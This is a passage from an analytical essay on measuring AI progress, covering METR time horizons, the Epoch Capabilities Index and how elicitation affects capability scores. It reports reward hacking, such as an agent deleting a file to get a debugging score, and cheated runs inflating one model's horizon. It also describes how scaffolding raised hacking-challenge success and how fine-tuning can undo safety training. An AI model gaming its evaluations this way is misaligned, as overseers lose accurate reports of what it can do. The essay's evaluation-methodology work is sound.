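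Agents have shorter time horizons on real research work than on METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents inside the company succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That would put the 50% horizon at around two to four hours, compared with 12 hours or more on METR's suite that year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. He concludes that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do now.

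Some of this discrepancy arises because METR times contractors who have never seen the project. A specialist who knows the code might finish up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges, so a task that counts as five hours on METR's scale could count as 30 minutes on OpenAI's. But Naam's gaps are larger than tenfold. Some of the excess may come from comparing the companies' data with an extrapolation of METR's trend rather than a METR measurement. The remaining explanation is that real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its set.

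### How the curve and the human times affect the horizon

The fitted curve can give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models sometimes fail them. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point outward. METR demonstrated this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

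METR then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version that gave all models the same slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. This suggests that METR has too little data to estimate β separately for each model, which is a reason to be wary of any argument that depends on one model's 80% horizon. The formula also treats every tenfold increase in human time as the same increase in difficulty, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

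Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the highest listed times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high by chance, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed and the best models' horizons are probably overestimated.

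To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on this estimate because the method extrapolates beyond the data, and it cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. As a cruder check, METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10% to 15%.

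Other conventions shorten the horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts, although a person working for six hours without finishing is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR excludes them on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that the human testers on RE-Bench were allowed to use language models, which would have made them faster and the horizons shorter.

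ErnestScribbler's more important result is that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that doubled every human time would also double every horizon, which would shift the line on a logarithmic chart upward without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length, which could be happening. METR may have used stronger people on harder tasks, though ErnestScribbler had no data to check this. METR's Tom Cunningham has also pointed out that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

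### Choosing the success rate

The table of slopes shows why 50% and 80% horizons can be so far apart. METR reports both and has found that they grow at similar rates. Both come from the same two fitted numbers, however, so neither independently confirms the other. When a model gets better at hard tasks, its fitted curve can become shallower, and its 80% horizon may then fall.

For some purposes even 80% is too low. The METR author notes that some work is worth automating only if reliability is at least 98%. But measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them broken. If 2% of tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero. For attackers, the useful success rate may be much lower than 50%, since someone who can easily retry might be satisfied with one success in ten.

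People also fail long tasks, so it is unclear why a model should have to reach a fixed success rate. A writer on LessWrong proposed measuring the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, where the human and model curves cross. By this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The faster growth comes partly from the geometry of the curves. Suppose that people have a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.4, and that a model has a slope of 0.7. If the model's 50% horizon is 60 minutes, the curves cross at 24 minutes, where both succeed about 66% of the time. If the model's 50% horizon doubles to 120 minutes, the curves cross at 120 minutes, so one doubling on METR's scale moves the crossing fivefold. When the slopes are nearly equal, a small improvement moves the crossing a long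 way, and a model that beats people at every length has no finite horizon on this measure.

The proposal's comparison with people is easier to interpret than an arbitrary 50% threshold. But it needs a reliable curve of human failure, which is the part of METR's data that METR trusts least. The 1.9-month figure is not evidence that the models improved three or four times faster than METR had reported.

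### Scoring runs in which the model cheats

An agent can pass a task without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. One AI system, for example, deleted a file to get a nearly perfect debugging score. METR checks its runs for reward hacking using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before METR decides their scores. METR also rewrote or dropped some tasks in the January 2026 update because they were easy to cheat on.

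The scoring rule makes little difference when cheating is rare, but it can matter when cheating is common. Suppose an agent attempts a long task six times, with two honest successes, three cheated passes and one failure. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts the cheated runs as failures, 67% if it drops them, and 83% if it counts them as passes. On a short task, this choice would barely move the fitted curve, because many other results constrain it. At the long end of the suite, where there are few tasks and hardly any model has failed them all, the choice can determine the estimated time horizon.

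In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating in the runs. The highest figure is over twenty times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. METR did not consider the figures robust.

None of the rules is fully correct. A cheated pass doesn't demonstrate the skill the task was meant to test, so counting it as a success can inflate the horizon without limit. Counting it as a failure assumes the model can't do something it may never have tried. Dropping the run avoids both assumptions but requires another, that the model would have done about as well on the cheated runs as on the honest ones, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when stuck. For a safety decision, it is sensible to report all the figures. The lowest is the best evidence of demonstrated skill, and the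 gap between the lowest and the highest shows how much the evaluator failed to find out.

### What the horizon does not mean

The hours in METR's time horizon measure how long tasks take people. The most common mistake is to read a 12-hour horizon as a claim that the model works by itself for 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's definition treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

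Models also fail half of the tasks at their horizon length, and someone has to find out which half, so people can't safely hand over all work shorter than the horizon. METR's tasks come with all the necessary information, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours than to a day's work by an experienced employee. METR also lists as a limitation that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI automates, since an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways. Small differences between models mean almost nothing. The author says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is three and a half hours or six and a half.

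Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that the measure gives almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or endanger anyone. He relies partly on differences METR itself had listed between its tasks and real work: a program must be able to score the answer, no other agents cooperate or compete with the model, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human timings come from a small and unrepresentative group.

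These are good reasons not to translate a horizon directly into jobs or attacks. For example, an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access for good, whereas an agent in most of METR's tasks can try something else. Witkin's conclusion still seems too strong. Every model faced the same unrealistic tasks, and the models' horizons, which run from seconds to hours, differ by far more than the errors he describes. The METR author makes roughly this defence. He stands by the rate of improvement on software and research tasks and regards any one model's exact horizon as secondary.

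### Why long tasks are hard to build and time

Measuring the longest time horizons more accurately requires more long tasks, which are expensive. Timing a 40-hour task with three people who all succeed takes 120 hours of paid specialist work and yields one data point. If half of the people fail, the cost grows, and METR discards the failed attempts. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had human times for only 5. The other 26 have estimated times, which are noisier, and this range of task lengths matters most for the newest models.

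Long tasks are also hard to keep realistic. They must be self-contained and scorable by a program, but months of real work usually involve colleagues, changing goals and results that people disagree about. AI companies train their models heavily on problems that a program can score, so models may do better on METR's tasks than on equally long work that can't be graded automatically. The METR author says that to avoid this, evaluators would have to build more realistic problems than the companies do, which is hard.

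For very long horizons, even the meaning of the unit becomes uncertain. A three-year horizon might mean that a model could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works alone for three years. At the time of the author's list, METR had no tasks in which a model worked with a person over many exchanges, so it could not choose between those readings.

METR's November 2026 update begins to cover work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgment that matters in AI research, and the models that did poorly on them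 belong to the same generation whose time horizon METR now puts at a working week.

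## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the dispute over equal steps

METR can put hours on its axis because it pays people to do its tasks and times them. Very few other benchmarks have such timings. Most also saturate within one to three years, so researchers can't use any single one to compare a model from 2023 with a model from 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

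The index doesn't require timing how long tasks take people, but its points have no meaning outside the index. Critics doubt that a 10-point gain is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If the amount varies, the index can't show whether progress is speeding up.

### Joining the benchmarks

The method resembles item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of mathematical models that relate an unobservable trait to the answers people give. Each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. The theory is used mainly in educational testing, where examiners can compare pupils who took different tests once a model has estimated how hard each question is. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied the theory to AI by treating tasks such as video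 games as the questions and AI systems as the pupils.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each whole benchmark as though it were one question. Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α determines how sharply the score rises with capability. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

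Running the equation backwards turns a score into a distance between model and benchmark:

α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the score. On a benchmark with α = 1, three scores convert as follows:

| Score | Score / (1 − score) | C − D |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.37 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 88% | 7.3 | +2 |

The model that scores 88% is therefore 3 units more capable than the one that scores 27%. Near the top of the benchmark, a small gain in score reflects a large gain in capability, so another 2 units would raise the score only from 88% to 98%.

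If α were 2, the same three scores would convert to −0.5, 0 and +1. A benchmark's slope depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty are very sensitive to differences between models, but only in a narrow range. If the same number of questions vary widely in difficulty, they cover a wide range with less precision at each point.

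A model that took two benchmarks links them on a common scale. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have α = 1. Model A scores 27% on the easy one. Model B scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, and model C scores 88% on the hard one. The easy benchmark places B 3 units above A, and the hard one places C 3 units above B. C is therefore 6 units above A, although no benchmark tested both A and C.

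Nobody knows the slopes, difficulties or capabilities in advance. Ho and colleagues start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and a computer adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. After dropping models with three or fewer scores, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

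The data can't determine the scale's zero or its unit, because the predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or double them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that these two models score 130 and 150.

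Epoch AI accepts that a single index value means nothing by itself, but it claims that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Equal steps would make the index an interval scale, like Celsius. Readers can also convert an index value back into expected benchmark scores. For example, according to Epoch AI, one version of GPT-5 mini with an index value of about 142 scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

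The equation's simplicity has drawbacks. It has no term for guessing, so a model that picks at random on a four-option test scores 25% and appears to be only 1.1 units below the benchmark's difficulty. It uses average scores, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double that benchmark's influence. It also describes each model with a single number, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Still, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained on average 81% of the variation in scores, which is good for such a crude equation.

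Evaluators have begun to use the same approach for dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* applies a modified version to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write code that exploits a software flaw. According to the website Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic uses Anthropic's own version of the index.

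Epoch AI scales all the specialised indices to the level of the general index, which makes them easy to misread. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. A cyber index can therefore show that one model is unusually good at hacking for its general level, but not whether models as a group are better at hacking than at mathematics, or how close any of them is to enabling a serious attack.

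### The trend, and the case for a speed-up in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since then. The best score among other models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The highest score in the data was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. If the trend continues, a model that sets a record on 1 January 2027 should score about 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176.

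Ho and colleagues had already found signs of a speed-up. When they used a computer to pick the date at which the trend changed, the result was April 2024, and progress was 1.95 times as fast after that date as before. They also ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, where it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average and 54% in the worst conditions. They therefore recommend it only for flagging changes that deserve a closer look.

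Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* made a stronger case with data from December 2021 to December 2025. It compared one straight line with two joined lines, and the two lines fitted better even after a penalty for complexity. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 on 8 April 2024. But only 17 of the 149 models set a new record, so the estimates are imprecise. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The analysis did not test whether progress had accelerated smoothly throughout.

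Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including exponential and hyperbolic ones, to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted results up to six months later. Three of the four measures showed acceleration. For those three, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures.

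Epoch AI therefore links the speed-up to reasoning models, but the dates fit poorly. If progress sped up in April 2024, it did so five months before o1-preview came out. METR's time horizon has a similar problem. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024 and points out that several models on it are not reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the change in October 2024, which fits its explanation better, but the gap between the two estimates shows that the data only loosely determine the date.

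The scores of non-reasoning models also suggest that something besides the arrival of reasoning models changed in 2024, either in how companies trained their models or in how the benchmarks measured them. In the data that Epoch AI published in 2026, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the next 11 months, to GPT-4.5. This comparison is rough because GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

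### Do the steps have to be equal?

Lizka Vaintrob first objects that most benchmarks are grab-bags of tasks scored by the fraction completed, which has no natural unit. Her example is FrontierMath, which has 300 problems. If a new model scores 20 percentage points higher, it may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. She thinks such scores can rank models loosely and mark milestones, but she would not use them to say that progress is slowing or that models are halfway to human level.

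Combining benchmarks could cancel out their individual distortions. Vaintrob doubts that it does, because benchmark designers respond to the same pressures and copy the same ideas. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

Gregory Lewis developed the objection further in his August 2026 essay on the missing y-axis. He accepts that the index ranks models fairly well but argues that we don't know its steps are equal, because they come from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well. The table below compares the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, scaled so that a rise from 27% to 50% is 1 unit on both.

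| Rise in score | Units on the logistic curve | Units on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 1.4 |

If a company released three models at equal intervals and they scored 50%, 88% and 98%, the logistic curve would show steady progress and the normal curve would show a slowdown of about a quarter. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which curve is right. Lewis compares this to IQ. Designers of traditional IQ tests rank people by their scores and convert the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the designers defined it that way.

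Lewis thinks the choice of curve is the smaller problem, since it mostly affects the fine detail. Even replacing each model's index score with its rank barely changes the overall picture, because the two correlate at about 0.97. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. That is good evidence that the index puts models in a sensible order, but much weaker evidence that its steps are equal, because any scale with roughly the same order would probably correlate well with the time horizon too.

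Lewis's main worry is that people build benchmarks to suit current models. A benchmark is useful to its designer if it separates current models from each other and from the next few, so designers respond to each new generation of models with benchmarks slightly beyond its abilities. If progress slowed and designers responded with tests that separated models across a smaller and smaller range of capability, scores on each new test could still rise as fast as before.

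The equation can in principle detect this, because it estimates each benchmark's slope. But the estimate depends on every benchmark following the same curve, only shifted or stretched, and a small departure from that curve can have a large effect. Suppose two models score 88% and 95% on an old benchmark, and 27% and 73% on a new one. The logistic curve puts them about 1 unit apart on the old benchmark. Their log-odds on the new benchmark differ by 2, so the new benchmark gets a slope of about 2.

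Suppose that 4% of the old benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, so that a perfect model would score 96%. The better model was then nearly at the ceiling, the real gap between the two models was about 2.2 units, and the new benchmark's slope should have been about 0.9. With the wrong slope, every later gain on the new benchmark counts for less than half of what it should. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that high error rates in some benchmarks limit the highest possible score.

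An analyst could drop the assumption of a common curve and use Mokken scaling, which assumes only that a more capable model is never less likely to succeed, but this gives only the order of the models. Alternatively, an analyst could build a set of benchmarks that all have the same slope. One unit would then change the log-odds of success by the same amount on every benchmark, much as 100 points of a chess rating mean the same thing against any opponent. Lewis thinks even this scale would accurately measure the wrong thing. It would measure how well models answer mathematics questions, and nobody knows how that relates to how good they are at mathematics.

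Schools face the same difficulty when they join tests for different ages into one scale. The same pupils' progress can appear to speed up or slow down with age, depending on the method used. Test designers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the index has a few dozen benchmarks and a few hundred models, and most of the models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

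### The index and the time horizon on one scale

The index rises roughly in a straight line, apart from the disputed bend in 2024, while METR's time horizon in hours rises exponentially. They look like rival accounts of AI progress, but Lewis argues that they are essentially the same picture with a different y-axis. METR's formula for the chance of success, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), can also be written as

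σ(β(ln h − ln t))

This has the same form as the equation behind the index, with the logarithm of the horizon, ln h, in place of capability and the logarithm of the human time, ln t, in place of difficulty. But METR fits a slope for each model instead of each task. More importantly, METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from how models score.

The choice of axis greatly changes how large a step looks. Lewis's example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, with 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If capability were proportional to the horizon in minutes, this single upgrade of one company's model would have been a larger advance than all previous progress in AI, a conclusion Lewis finds absurd.

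In doublings, the step is log₂(719/293), or about 1.3. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was about 6 doublings. Epoch AI's scores for the same models give a similar picture:

| Axis | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Second step as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in minutes | about 290 | 426 | about 150% |
| Horizon in doublings | about 6 | 1.3 | about 20% |
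| Epoch Capabilities Index | 24 points | 5 points | about 20% |

The close match between the last two rows is partly luck, given how uncertain Opus 4.6's horizon is. But when Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, and this pair of models fits that.

Lewis's argument does not depend on the exact horizon of Opus 4.6. In any quantity that keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as everything before it. His example shows that hours of human work and most people's idea of capability can't both rise in equal steps. It doesn't show which is wrong. Lewis acknowledges that human intuition may compress large differences in ability, as our eyes and ears compress differences in brightness and loudness.

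His own explanation is that human time grows exponentially with difficulty:

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Suppose each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by ten, so that tasks take 1, 10, 100 and then 1,000 minutes. If a model improves by one step every year, its progress is constant on the difficulty scale, but its time horizon grows tenfold annually. The exponential growth would then come from how much longer people take on harder tasks, rather than from anything special about AI.

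Research on human testing gives this some support. The times people take on tests usually follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Differences in ability seem to multiply the time instead of adding to it. METR's staff completed some tasks from their own code about ten times faster than contractors did, but few people would conclude that the staff were ten times as capable.

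The formula also implies that a task's length depends on who attempts it. A two-hour task becomes a one-hour task for stronger people or a four-hour task for weaker ones. Like other constant errors in the human times, this has little effect on METR's doubling time, but it makes it harder to give any special meaning to a horizon of one day or one month.

METR can reply that it never needed hours to be proportional to capability. An hour of skilled work is a natural unit that employers pay for, and anyone can check whether a claim that horizons double every few months is wrong. This reply works well for forecasting which tasks models will complete. It doesn't support the inference, which readers of METR's chart often make, that AI capability is growing exponentially because horizons are.

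### A possible artefact shared by both measures

Epoch AI treats the faster growth of METR's horizons in 2024 as support for its own finding. Lewis suggests that the same flaw could produce both results, because each measure combines older, easier tests with newer tests that separate models more sharply.

METR joins the SWAA tasks, single steps of software work that take people up to 30 seconds, to the longer HCAST tasks. A long task resembles a chain of short ones, so a small rise in the success rate per step becomes a much larger rise on the whole task. A steadily improving model's total score would therefore rise slowly while it was working through the short tasks, then quickly once it reached the long ones. Lewis finds that the models' total scores began to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out.

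A difference in slope between short and long tasks would also explain why the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell when METR altered the data so that the model passed every short task. A single curve fitted to both kinds of task would have an intermediate slope, and removing the failures on short tasks would let it fit the steeper slope of the long ones more closely.

The timing does not fit this account well. GPT-4 already had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, well past the 30-second limit of the short tasks. If the seam caused the acceleration, the acceleration should have appeared around then, a year before the dates that most analyses give. The seam may have distorted METR's early trend without being the main cause of the change in 2024.

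For the index, Lewis points to the many benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where new models were improving fastest. Adding them shifts the meaning of "general capability" towards the new models' strengths, so these models rise above the old trend. As he expected, the benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as the older ones. However, designers would also get steeper slopes by choosing questions of similar difficulty near the level of the best models, and a correctly estimated slope doesn't create acceleration by itself. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive.

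Epoch AI compared four measures partly to check whether its index was misleading. The other three were METR's horizon, a mathematics index built from individual questions, and WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with the data spread evenly over time, so that a burst of releases would not look like a burst of progress. The main results held, but this check doesn't address changes in the mix of benchmarks.

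WeirdML was the only measure that showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their training on such restricted conditions, and notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. Lewis reads the result as support for his view, since WeirdML is a single benchmark and so has no seam between benchmarks. He also thinks the mathematics index bends less than the main one, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see. A smaller bend would fit his account because only one of the mathematics index's component benchmarks came out before 2024.

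The evidence favours a real speed-up in mathematics and programming, but its size is very uncertain. Models plainly gained skills in these areas after 2024, and a measurement artefact would have had to affect several differently built measures at about the same time. The case for a speed-up in general capability is much weaker. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on work that a computer can check, which companies can train models to do directly. Someone assessing biological risk, for example, shouldn't assume that models' ability to help in a laboratory also began improving twice as fast in 2024.

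### Rating what each task demands

Another approach tries to measure the difficulty of tasks independently of how current models perform. In the "general scales" method of Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025), a language model scores each task on 18 rubrics for what it demands, such as logical reasoning, specialised knowledge or attention to detail. The researchers then find the level of each demand at which a tested model's success rate falls to about half, which gives a profile of its abilities instead of a single number.

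This answers part of Lewis's complaint, because a new batch of coding benchmarks would add more tasks at certain levels without changing what the levels mean. The rubrics also suit dangerous-capability evaluations, because an evaluator could use them to rate the steps of an attack and see which demands still exceed a model's abilities. But a rubric doesn't guarantee equal steps between levels. Going from level 2 to level 3 may take more improvement than going from level 3 to level 4, and a language model's ratings may reflect what is hard for people or easy to describe rather than what is hard for other models.

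### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful test of the 2024 acceleration would give every major model since 2022 the same set of questions. The set would include the same kinds of questions at every level of difficulty, from ones that GPT-3.5 sometimes answers correctly to ones that current models cannot answer. If the acceleration disappeared, Lewis's explanation would look right. If it remained, and also appeared in subjects that companies had not trained their models for, Epoch AI's claim of a general speed-up would be much stronger. Epoch AI says the shortage of benchmarks with such a wide range is the main limit on its analysis.

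An easier check would use results on individual questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls on evaluators to publish these. Researchers could then estimate the shape of each benchmark's curve instead of assuming it, correct for guessing and broken questions, and test whether a benchmark measures one ability or is also affected by factors such as question format and memorised answers. They could also refit the index with different curves and see whether the change of pace in 2024 still appears. For METR's data, they could give the short tasks their own slope, or leave them out, and look for the same change among the models released since GPT-4.

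None of these tests would prove that 10 points on the index always represent the same amount of capability, since that requires an independent measure of capability. Lewis compares the situation to early work on temperature. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so equal steps on a mercury thermometer were not equal on an alcohol one. Scientists resolved this by gradually improving their instruments and their theory of heat together, using freezing and boiling points as fixed references. AI researchers have few such references and no comparable theory.

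## How elicitation changes the measured capability

METR's horizon and Epoch AI's index are both calculated from test scores, and a score depends partly on how hard the evaluator worked to get it. In one series of tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 hacking exercises with a crude agent and 79 with a better one. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the best score the model could have reached. Nobody can measure it exactly, because the best possible score is unknown. But if an evaluator improves the set-up without changing the model and the score rises, the original gap was at least as large as the rise.

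| Part of the set-up | What the evaluator decides |
|---|---|
| Prompt | What instructions and solved examples to give, and whether the model should reason before it acts |
| Scaffold | How the software runs the model's turns and what it keeps in memory |
| Tools | Which programs the model can use, such as a code interpreter or a web browser |
| Attempts | How often the model may start again, and whether it learns that an answer was wrong |
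| Token budget | How much text the model may read and write before the run ends |
| Fine-tuning | Whether to train the model further, on worked examples or on its own successes |
| Refusals | Whether to test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests |

A model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero, the same as a model that can't write one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites several experiments in which a little fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. A refusal is therefore poor evidence about what someone could do with a copy of the model's weights.

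Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the prompt then supplies the skill.

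A model that succeeds in a fair test has the capability, but one that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, other tools or a larger budget. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability. It is no longer a lower bound if the model cheats or recites a memorised answer. The score can also mislead if the test gives help that a real attacker wouldn't have, such as a message after each wrong answer.

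### The InterCode-CTF exercises

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. The agent gets a short description and an isolated computer, where it types commands to find a piece of hidden text, then submits it. Some challenges only require looking through files, while others require working out what a disguised program does. *InterCode* (2023), which describes the underlying software, notes that people and agents usually need trial and error to solve them.

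In DeepMind's 2024 evaluations, Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 hacking challenges, or about 30%. That December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, by Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, reported a score of 81 out of 85, or 95%. Their agent used GPT-4o to reason and act and o1-preview to plan, and it had up to five attempts at each challenge. The paper doesn't report how many attempts DeepMind allowed.

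The lists of challenges also differed. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade dropped 15 of the original 100, mostly because they needed internet resources that no longer worked. DeepMind's list left out some others. Dropping challenges can substantially change how agents compare. An earlier agent, EnIGMA, had solved 72 of the full 100. If all of those were among Palisade's 85, EnIGMA's score on the shorter list would be 85%, and more than half of Palisade's apparent lead over it would come from the dropped challenges.

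The gap of about 65 points between DeepMind and Palisade therefore mixes a change of model with a change of elicitation and a small change of test. Palisade didn't run Gemini 1.0, so its results can't separate these effects. But Turtayev and colleagues did test GPT-4o with several set-ups:

| Set-up with GPT-4o | Attempts | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 1 | 26 |
| Baseline agent | 10 | 43 |
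| Improved agent, GPT-4o also plans | 5 | 79 |
| Improved agent, o1-preview plans | 5 | 81 |

The baseline agent, modelled on InterCode's original design, could issue 10 commands per attempt. It could see only the last five and at most 500 characters of each result. It often found the answer but ran out of turns before submitting it. The improved agent had 30 turns, a full history and a computer with common hacking programs already installed. It also made a plan once during the attempt and used ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes down a thought before each command.

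Better elicitation raised GPT-4o's score from 31% to 93%, and using a stronger model for planning added only two solved challenges. The crude agent also produced a ranking of the models that was wrong, or at least very misleading. With that agent and one attempt each, GPT-4 solved 40 challenges, the newer GPT-4o 26 and o1-preview 49. But the small, cheap GPT-4o mini solved 71 when it did the reasoning and acting in the improved agent, with five attempts.

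It's harder to say which improvement mattered most. Turtayev and colleagues removed the improvements one at a time from the best set-up. The agent solved four fewer challenges when limited to 10 turns again, three fewer without the planning step, and eight fewer without the fixed format for commands and answers. These losses are much smaller than the total gain, probably because five attempts and the remaining improvements compensated for the missing one. Differences of two or three challenges may also be luck, since an agent could solve a challenge once and fail it the next time with identical settings. A more elaborate agent that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better than the simpler one.

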